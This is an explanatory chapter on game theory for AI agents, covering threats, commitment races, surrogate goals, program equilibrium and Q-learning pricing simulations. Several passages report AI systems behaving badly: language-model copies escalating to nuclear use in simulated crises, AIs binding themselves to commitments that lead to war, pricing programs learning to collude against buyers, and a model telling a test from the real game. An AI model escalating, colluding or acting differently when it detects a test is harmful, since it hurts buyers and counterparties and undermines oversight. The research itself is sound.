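An AI agent that deals with thousands of counterparties is in much the same position as the chain store, provided each counterparty can find out how it treated the others. An agent that meets its opponent once, unobserved, has no reputation to protect, but it could still make its threat credible by binding itself in advance to carry it out. If the chain store had signed a contract to pay 3 to charity whenever it shared a market, sharing would be worth −1 and fighting would be better even in the last town.

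### Punishment in repeated chicken

Repeated chicken needs no such contract. Suppose both drivers swerve in every round, and if one ever goes straight, that driver must swerve for the rest of the game while the other goes straight. Mutual swerving is worth 0 a round. A driver who breaks the pattern gets +1 now and −1 in every later round, so breaking it doesn't pay if

1 − δ / (1 − δ) ≤ 0, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2

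The threat is credible because one driver swerving while the other goes straight is an equilibrium of the stage game. No credible punishment could be harsher, since a driver can always limit the loss to 1 per round by swerving. A milder punishment works only if the drivers are more patient. If they responded to a defection by switching to the equilibrium in which both randomize, the defector would lose only 0.1 per round, and δ would have to be at least 10/11.

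Under grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, ending cooperation hurts the punisher too. In chicken, the punisher gains from the other driver's defection, getting +1 a round instead of 0. This makes the threat more believable, but it also gives each driver a reason to treat an honest mistake as a defection. The drivers must also agree about who broke the rule, because they crash if each thinks the other must now swerve. A long game doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. At any discount factor δ, there is an equilibrium in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves.

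### Threats that leave something to chance

A one-off threat of disaster is hard to believe when the disaster would hit both sides. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash but can make a crash more likely, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by complying. This works only if there are speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were safe below 60 and sure to skid off the road at 60, the driver would have no credible threat.

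The risk has to be large enough to persuade the opponent and small enough for the threatener to accept. Suppose a challenger has seized something worth 3 to it and 5 to the defender, and each side would lose 100 in a war. The defender won't deliberately start a war to recover it. But it can put its forces on alert, which creates a 4% risk of accidental war each day. A challenger that held out for one more day would average 0.96 × 3 − 0.04 × 100 = −1.12, even if the defender gave up the day after, so it does better to withdraw. A defender that expects this will accept one day of risk, with an average loss of 4, to avoid losing 5.

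Any daily risk between about 2.9% and 5% would be high enough to make the challenger withdraw and low enough for the defender to accept. If the stakes were reversed, with 5 for the challenger to gain and 3 for the defender to lose, no risk would meet both conditions. Such threats therefore favour the side that cares more about the dispute, which may not be the stronger side.

They also require the danger to be truly outside the threatener's control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, argues that human emotions can bring chance into a crisis in ways that contradict the rational theory. A program could set the risk precisely by drawing a random number, but its opponent would have to believe that the program's owner wouldn't step in if the number triggered the threatened action. Credible threats also don't always produce restraint. In the simulated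 nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude, whose threats were highly credible, still escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to states that build AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The main objection, set out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Rivals are therefore more likely to miss a state that races ahead and to sabotage one that doesn't, and both errors weaken deterrence.

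### Commitment races

People find it hard to bind themselves to a course of action, but an AI agent might do so through a change to its code. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could be dangerous. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment that another agent has already made and that it cannot change. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, and may bind itself before it has thought the matter through.

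The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each program a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each learns of the other's demand only after fixing its own. In Kokotajlo's example, both AIs mean well. Each commits itself to punishing bullies, but they use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other, and they go to war when they meet years later.

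One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AI agents might not either. Kokotajlo replies that the agents could make more drastic commitments than people can, prove them more easily and have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

How much an agent gains by committing first depends on whether others give in. If Row throws out the steering wheel and Column refuses to swerve with probability s, Row averages (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s. This is less than the 0 from mutual swerving when s is above 1/11, so Row has no reason to commit if it knows Column is that stubborn. But Column has to make its stubbornness known before Row acts, which is itself an early commitment. A compulsory waiting period, during which agents could see each other's commitments and withdraw their own, would prevent some collisions, although it could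 start new races.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Another approach lets agents bargain as hard as they otherwise would but makes a breakdown less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a market. (Using a threat to make someone act, rather than to stop them acting, is called compellence.) Bob could give his agent a "surrogate goal" of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

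Alice might still threaten the advertisements, since both threats work equally well. Bob could address this by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of building such a goal into language-model agents, using 101 scenarios. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The original is hidden because seeing that the threatened action is harmless could make the model less likely to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's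 other behaviour. The experiments tested whether an agent responded to both kinds of threat alike. The scheme requires this, but a real opponent still might not trust it.

Surrogate goals are a special case of a "safe Pareto improvement", a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both commissions raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. The two countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war.

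| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Row demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Column demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries' results differ only when both commissions demand the desert, and then each country gains 4. In the equilibrium where both commissions randomize, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it in one case out of 16, which raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often this would happen or agree on who deserves the desert. But each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country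 could send an army against an unarmed rival.

The scheme assumes that the commissions ignore options that are always worse and play games with the same structure in the same way. It also needs a harmless substitute for the disaster. Two drivers in ordinary chicken have no such substitute, but their agents could drive in a simulation and treat a simulated crash as if it were real.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how payments between the players can help. In their version of chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. One player can also concede, which gives the other player 8 and itself nothing, so it would never normally do so. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, having already agreed what they will do and pay for each combination. If only one writes "dare", the player who can concede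 does so, and they divide the 8 so that the one who wrote "dare" gets 5 and the other gets 3 instead of 1. If both write "dare", they still crash five times out of twelve, but each loses 2 on average instead of 9. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives to dare or swerve as before.

It is less clear that agents would agree to such schemes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, an agent may demand more when it expects a breakdown to do little harm. In the desert example, a commission that came to see an unarmed clash as worth 1 would do better to demand the desert whatever the other commission did. If it behaved the same way towards a country that hadn't joined the scheme, war would become more likely. Agents could also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

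*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial answer in which two programs replace a wasteful outcome with a better one only if both are written to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that this result holds only if each agent can check how the other would have responded to different commitments.

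## Agents that are copies or can read each other's code

People playing a game have to guess what the other player will do. If a player is a program, its owner can share the code, and the other side can read it, run it to see what it does, or use the same program. This can be enough to produce cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Game theorists study agents that can read each other's code using "program games". Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code as input and then outputs a move. The programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

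### Cooperating only with an identical text

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to open some private disk space to public use. His solution is a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3 points. If Row submits anything else, Column's program finds a difference and defects, so Row gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching. The prisoners' promises failed because each could promise silence and then confess. That can't happen here, because the program that the other side reads is also the program that makes the move.

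The weakness of this approach is that even a trivial difference between the two texts prevents cooperation. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect. Two programmers who implemented the same idea separately would almost certainly get 1 point each. A program could instead accept any text on a list, but somebody would have to write the list in advance.

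Looser checks are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he recalls, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating if there is a proof

A more natural idea is to run the other program and copy its move. If both players submit programs that do this, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on without end, so neither produces a move.

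*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of running that program. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never prove anything false, FairBot can't cooperate with a program that defects against it.

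It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because mutual cooperation is consistent with their rule and mutual defection seems to be too. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the question. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because the first statement seems to mean only that proofs are reliable. But a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove that all its proofs are reliable, so the condition holds only for special choices of P.

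"Both FairBots cooperate" is one of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate.
2. That proof also shows that Column's program cooperates, so Row's program will find what it is looking for and cooperate.
3. In the same way, Column's program will find a proof that Row's cooperates, and cooperate too.
4. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.

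The formal system can carry out these steps itself, because they use only the definition of FairBot. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove without the assumption in step 1 that both programs cooperate. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, so each player gets 3 points.

The wording of the rule matters. If two programs each defect when they can prove the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, they will defect against each other, even though this rule sounds equally fair. The proof is the same argument with the two moves swapped.

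Two versions of FairBot cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A FairBot with no limit on proof length might search forever, but Critch showed that two versions that give up after proofs of a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

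In practice, the proofs are hard to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, the kind of program that most current AI agents run on.

### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to avoid the endless loop that can arise when two programs simulate each other. The paper's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

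Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it simulates Column's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates Row's. The chain of simulations has an average length of (1 − ε)/ε = 19. The chance that it reaches 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated. Row's program therefore always cooperates, and so does Column's, which runs its own chain.

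Now suppose Row submits "always defect" instead. Column's program still cooperates outright with probability ε. The rest of the time it simulates Row's program, sees it defect and defects too. Row's average is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This doesn't exceed the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.05, Row would get only 1.2 points.

Row could also try a program that defects some of the time. If it cooperates with probability p, Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, because the simulation draws fresh random numbers. When ε is 1/2 and Row's program flips a fair coin, Column cooperates three-quarters of the time and Row averages 3.125, slightly more than 3. With the standard payoffs, such mixtures average more than 3 only when ε is above 1/3, so two of Oesterheld's programs are in equilibrium only when ε is 1/3 or less. This hardly matters in practice,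 since ε is meant to be small. A smaller ε does require more computation, and at ε = 0.01 the average chain has 99 simulations.

The program is in effect tit-for-tat in a single round. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, copying the simulated move corresponds to its later moves, and 1 − ε corresponds to the continuation probability δ. The limits on ε of 1/2 and 1/3 therefore match the δ values of 1/2 and 2/3 at which tit-for-tat starts to deter constant defection and a single defection, respectively.

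Programmers who haven't spoken to each other might choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the simulating program also cooperates with a slightly modified PrudentBot. The program that cooperates only when the other program's text is identical to its own cooperates with none of them.

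Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each program then has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Without shared random numbers, two players who need to punish a third together may get different results from their simulations, so one may punish while the other doesn't. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulating programs then can't reach some program equilibria.

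### Bad outcomes can be equilibria too

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Any combination of strategies, including random ones, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it. The players all submit the same program, which plays this combination if all the programs' texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

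Mutual cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. In another, Row can cooperate every time and Column only 60% of the time, so that Row averages 1.8 points and Column 3.8. Row can't do better by submitting a different program, because Column's program would then defect and Row would get at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. In chicken, submitting a program that goes straight regardless of the other program's code is like throwing out the steering wheel, and if both owners do it, they crash.

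Players who can read each other's code can therefore cooperate in a single round, but as in repeated games, they still have to settle on one equilibrium among many. Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such theorems because many of the equilibria are very bad for some of the players.

### Copies that can't read each other

Two customers may use the same model as their agent, and the copies may meet without seeing each other's code. One argument that they should still cooperate is that both copies will reason their way to the same choice, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 point each.

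Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called this way of thinking "superrationality". He compared it to two children in different places who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither affects the other. In 1983 he tried the idea on twenty friends, using the standard payoffs in dollars. Each friend made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, was among the defectors. One cooperator said he chose to cooperate because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

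The friends' choices show how weak the argument is when players only roughly resemble each other, but they don't show what copies should do, because the friends were not copies. If the other player makes the same choice as Row with probability m, Row expects 3m points from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

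Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected the argument to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you get a closed box and can also take a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000. Lewis observed that one way to predict a person's choice is to see what a replica does in the same position, and that a fellow prisoner is a rough replica. Leaving the $1,000 then corresponds to cooperating. With these amounts, people who treat their own choice as evidence about the other prisoner's should cooperate if they think the two choices are more than 50.05% likely to match.

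Lewis thought the prisoners should defect, however alike they were. Your cooperation would be evidence that your copy will cooperate too, but it wouldn't cause that choice, so defecting is still the dominant action.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) replied that an exact double would be bound to do whatever you did. He argued that your act "quasi-causes" the double's act, and that this ensures an outcome just as well as real causation does. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by what it causes or by what you should expect once you have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both views still have committed defenders.

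The dispute matters less for someone who designs an agent than for the agent itself. An owner who writes one program for both sides of a game causes both moves, so even on Lewis's view the owner should make it cooperate. This is also true if the program can randomize. If each copy independently cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. But if two owners choose their programs separately and can't see each other's choice, each would gain by switching to a program that defects, so they face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

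Copies of a language model are also less alike than the argument requires. They usually have different instructions and conversation histories, and most models generate text partly at random. Two copies that each independently cooperate 60% of the time make the same move in only 52% of games.

### What real systems lack

Program games assume that each player sees the program that will run. Real owners often have reasons to hide it. A trading firm, for example, would lose money if competitors knew how its software worked. An owner could also publish one program and run another. If Row displays a cooperative program and secretly runs "always defect", it gets 5 points, so each side needs a way to check that the published program is the one making the decision. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, come closest to meeting this condition.

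Even an honest owner of a language-model agent may find it hard to disclose enough about the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the written prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. But the other side may not have the model, and a single test run shows only one of the moves the agent might make. The simulating program also relies on its opponent being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. A language model might notice the difference if the test leaves out its earlier messages or its access to real accounts.

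Agents may not need to reveal all their code to cooperate. Oesterheld described to Filan a version of the program game in which each program learns only how similar the other program is to itself, and said that under some conditions this adds only good equilibria. Researchers have tried related ideas with language models by telling a model that its partner is similar or by having models write the programs.

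## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

In theory, two patient sellers can sustain high prices, competitive prices or almost anything in between. Economists let learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets to see which prices they reach. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989.

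### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates, with one entry for each action in each situation, or "state". Each entry is the estimated total profit from taking that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards, with later rounds discounted by δ. In the example of two shops that can each charge $16 or $14, the state could be the pair of prices from the previous round. There would then be four states and two possible actions, so the table would have eight entries.

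After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and both shops charged $16 in the last round. Row's program values charging $14 in this state at $52,000 and charging $16 at $51,500, so it cuts its price to $14 and earns $4,000. In the new state, where Row has just undercut Column, its best estimate is only $45,000. The update is

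0.85 × 52,000 + 0.15 × (4,000 + 0.95 × 45,000) = 51,212.50

Undercutting now scores lower in the program's table than staying at $16, so the program will keep its price there the next time both shops have charged $16. The table records that low profits tend to follow a price cut, but it has no entry for a rival or a punishment.

A program that always took the action it estimated to be best would never correct an estimate that was too low. Q-learning programs therefore "explore" by sometimes choosing a price at random, usually less often as time passes. Under certain conditions, a single program in an unchanging environment eventually finds the best policy. A program whose rival is also learning has no such guarantee, because the best price keeps changing.

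### The founding study

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs compete in a market with slightly different products, so the cheaper seller gained customers without taking them all. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The one-shot Nash equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each program chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 based only on the previous round, with a δ of 0.95. Each program's table had 3,375 entries.

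Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded. In their main experiment, a program chose prices at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2% of the time after a million. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, sessions lasted 850,000 rounds on average.

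They measured the result with an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, πᴺ is the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and πᴹ is each seller's profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across all the combinations. The table shows how changes to the main experiment affected the index.

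| Change to the market or the programs | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| **None** | 85% |
| **Three sellers** | 64% |
| **Four sellers** | 56% |
| **One seller's costs are half the other's** | 76% |
| **100 possible prices** | 70% |
| **Large random swings in demand** | 70% |
| **A competitor enters and leaves at random** | under 60% |
| **δ = 0.35** | 16% |

The profit gain falls with more sellers, as expected from the rising threshold for δ. The 16% gain in the last row is close to the competitive level, because rounding the Nash price up to the next available price would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory, which can't punish rivals, also priced almost competitively.

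Q-learning programs can also learn to collude when they set prices in turn rather than at the same time, as Klein (2021) showed in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*. The programs could learn collusive equilibria when few prices were available. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly settled into price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

### The forced price cut

Programs can keep prices high without deterring each other. In an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs that chose how much to produce held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory and were set to maximize only the current round's profit, so the threat of punishment can't have been the reason.

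Calvano and colleagues took trained programs and forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would bring it the most profit in that round. Both programs then went back to their own strategies. The rival cut its price in the next round. For example, if both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54. In most cases, prices were back at their old level after five to seven rounds. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and cost the seller that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

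When the forced price cut was small, both sellers charged even less in the next round. This fits punishment better than a drift back to normal prices.

None of the programs learned grim trigger, which can't recover from the accidental price cuts that exploration causes. In 92% of sessions in the main experiment, the trained programs returned to their usual prices whatever pair of prices they started from.

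### High prices that nobody is defending

The most detailed criticism comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the market to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. With one round of memory, each seller has 16 possible strategies, few enough to check all 256 pairs. Once exploration has faded, only three pairs are equilibria at a δ of 0.95: both sellers always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay-lose-shift. (Win-stay-lose-shift punishes too mildly under the standard payoffs. Here, undercutting gains a seller only 0.03 and costs it 0.11 in the next round.)

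In 1,000 simulations, 41% ended with both sellers playing win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% with grim trigger and 3.6% with constant low prices. The other 53% ended in pairs of strategies that weren't equilibria, so at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices didn't come from collusive equilibria.

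den Boer and colleagues also show how the forced price cut can mislead. Suppose Column responds to being undercut by charging the low price for one round. Row never responds to being undercut, but charges the low price for one more round after undercutting Column. If an experimenter forces Row to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But Column could undercut Row in every round and Row would do nothing about it.

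Calvano and colleagues had partly dealt with this problem by calculating each program's best reply to the other's final strategy. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, both programs played a best reply. On average, a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not playing one. The programs did worse in states they rarely reached, and very few pairs formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, so some of the punishments weren't worth carrying out.

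High prices can also arise because the programs have tried too few alternatives. Suppose the programs of the $16 and $14 shops have no memory and always change their prices together. Each earns more at $16 than at $14, and never tries undercutting its rival, which would earn it more still. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), Hansen and colleagues showed in 2021 that identical programs with no randomness can get stuck in this way. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise found that programs without enough memory to make threats reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited. They call such outcomes "seemingly collusive".

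This explanation fits the founding study less well. In that study, the profit gain tended to be largest when the programs explored extensively, although very long exploration eventually lowered it. Sellers also earned more with settings that produced harsher punishments (a correlation of 0.76). If the programs had simply failed to notice that undercutting is profitable, it is hard to see why removing their memory would lower prices. The evidence that these programs learned to punish is fairly good, but it doesn't show that every learning program that charges high prices has done so. For example, den Boer and colleagues cite a finding by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that programs arrived at competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged.

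### Long training and identical settings

The time the programs need to learn is a more serious problem. Sellers on Amazon can update prices every 15 minutes, and at that rate 850,000 rounds would take 24 years. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor δ of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the present value of a seller's total profits. In those first 165 rounds, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. Random choice gives a profit gain of about 50%, because most of the 15 available prices are above the Nash price.

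A δ of 0.95 is far too low for rounds of 15 minutes. A seller who discounts the future at 10% a year would have a δ of about 0.999997, and profits from year 24 onwards would make up about a tenth of the total. But Q-learning works badly when δ is so close to 1. In the two-price market, the share of simulations that ended in collusive equilibria fell towards zero.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both sellers must use the same program, settings and price list, and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. It argues that this much matching suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

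Sellers could train their programs privately before using them. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is "still difficult to assess".

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether sellers would choose such programs from several options. They trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs and sorted many of them into three groups. One group colluded little with its training partners, another colluded but was easy for a well-chosen opponent to exploit, and the third colluded and was hard to exploit. They then set up a "meta-game" with ten options, in which each seller chose either a group and a learning rate or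 an untrained program. The chosen programs played 10,000 rounds, or about three months of 15-minute updates, against programs they hadn't trained with.

When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the meta-game had an equilibrium with a profit gain of about 70%. Both sellers chose programs that colluded but were easy to exploit, and gave them a high learning rate so they could adapt quickly. In another equilibrium, where sellers randomized among options, the profit gain was about 50%. Collusion can therefore arise between programs that trained separately, even when each seller could choose differently.

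Luo and colleagues found that collusion disappeared when one seller's cost fell to 0.8, because that seller did better with a program that competed. The founding study found a profit gain of 76% with a much larger cost difference, but its sellers couldn't choose a different kind of program. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion over 3,000 rounds than over 10,000, and less when programs started with low estimates of future profit.

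Programs that had trained together reached a profit gain of over 80% with little or no adjustment. This pattern might help investigators recognise sellers who had coordinated beforehand.

A simulation can show that pricing programs are able to collude without being told to, and what conditions this depends on. The experimenter can inspect a program's whole strategy and change one condition at a time. But a simulation can't show how common such programs are or how firms train them, and firms typically don't disclose this.

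### Two kinds of regret

Some results in learning theory hold for whole classes of programs, whatever their settings. The theory describes a program by its "regret", which is how much more the program would have earned by using a different rule against the same prices from its rival.

External regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Swap regret (also called calibrated regret) allows a more detailed change, in which the seller goes through its prices one by one and replaces every use of each with whatever would have earned more in those rounds. If u(p, r) is the profit from charging p when the rival charges r, and the seller charged pₜ in round t against the rival's rₜ, then

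external regret = max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)

swap regret = max over f of Σ u(f(pₜ), rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)

where f is any rule that replaces each price with a price. A program has "no regret" of either kind if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero however the rival behaves.

The difference matters for prices. Suppose the two shops can charge any whole-dollar price from $11 to $16. In every ten rounds, they both charge $16 four times and both charge $13 six times. Each earns 4 × $3,000 + 6 × $1,500 = $21,000. The table shows what one shop would have earned by charging the same price in all ten rounds.

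| Fixed price | Profit over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| **$11** | $10,000 |
| **$12** | $20,000 |
| **$13** | $21,000 |
| **$14** | $16,000 |
| **$15** | $20,000 |
| **$16** | $12,000 |

No fixed price would have brought either shop more than $21,000, so neither has any external regret, even though the average price is $14.20 and the competitive price is at most $12. But each shop has a lot of swap regret. Charging $15 whenever it charged $16 would have brought in another $8,000, and charging $12 whenever it charged $13 would have brought in another $3,000.

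If neither seller has swap regret, their prices form a correlated equilibrium, as in the traffic-light example. In simple price competition, every correlated equilibrium has low prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang, and separately Chassang and Ortner, proved that the average price then approaches the competitive level. A proposed audit of pricing software is based on this result. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices also become competitive when both sellers use one of several common no-external-regret methods, which favour the prices that would have worked best against the rival's past prices.

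### Near-monopoly prices without threats

These results require both sellers to use such programs. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one does. The other seller draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, regardless of what the first seller does, so it can't threaten the first seller.

The learning seller ends up with the price that earns the most against the rival's distribution of prices, so the rival can choose a distribution that makes a high price best. Suppose Row is the learning seller, Column is the rival, and both can charge any price up to $16. If Column's margin over the $10 cost exceeds m with probability c/m, Row expects to earn c per buyer at any margin m between c and $6. If Column is then slightly more likely to charge $16, Row's best price is just below $16.

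Row then sells only when Column charges the full $16, which happens with probability c/6, and earns an average of c per buyer. Column sells in all other rounds and earns an average of c × ln(6/c) per buyer. Column's average is largest when c is 6/e, or about $2.21. At that value, with 1,000 buyers, each shop earns about $2,200 a round and the average price is about $14.41. If both had no swap regret, the price would be close to $10.

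The average margin is 2/e, or about 74%, of the highest possible margin. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same figure by computer for markets with up to 200 price levels. They proved more generally that if one seller learns with no external regret and its rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers' profits and the average price stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly level, although the fraction they could prove is small.

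Neither seller has a reason to switch programs. Row is already charging the best price against Column's distribution of prices. Column would sell more at first by always charging slightly less than Row, but Row would then learn to charge less too. Column therefore isn't making a mistake, even though its regret is high when calculated with Row's prices held fixed.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them, so this case wouldn't qualify, even though buyers are still worse off. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that a regulator who tests both sellers for swap regret would still catch the rival. That is right, but the regulator would then be penalising a seller whose prices don't respond to its competitor.

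### Trading algorithms

In financial markets, programs can interact so often that a million rounds may take days or hours. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that have private information about an asset's value. According to Yang's (2025) discussion of the paper, the traders use Q-learning in a repeated version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 market model. In that model, a trader that buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals some of its private information. Informed traders would earn more together if each placed smaller orders, but each has an incentive to trade more aggressively than the others.

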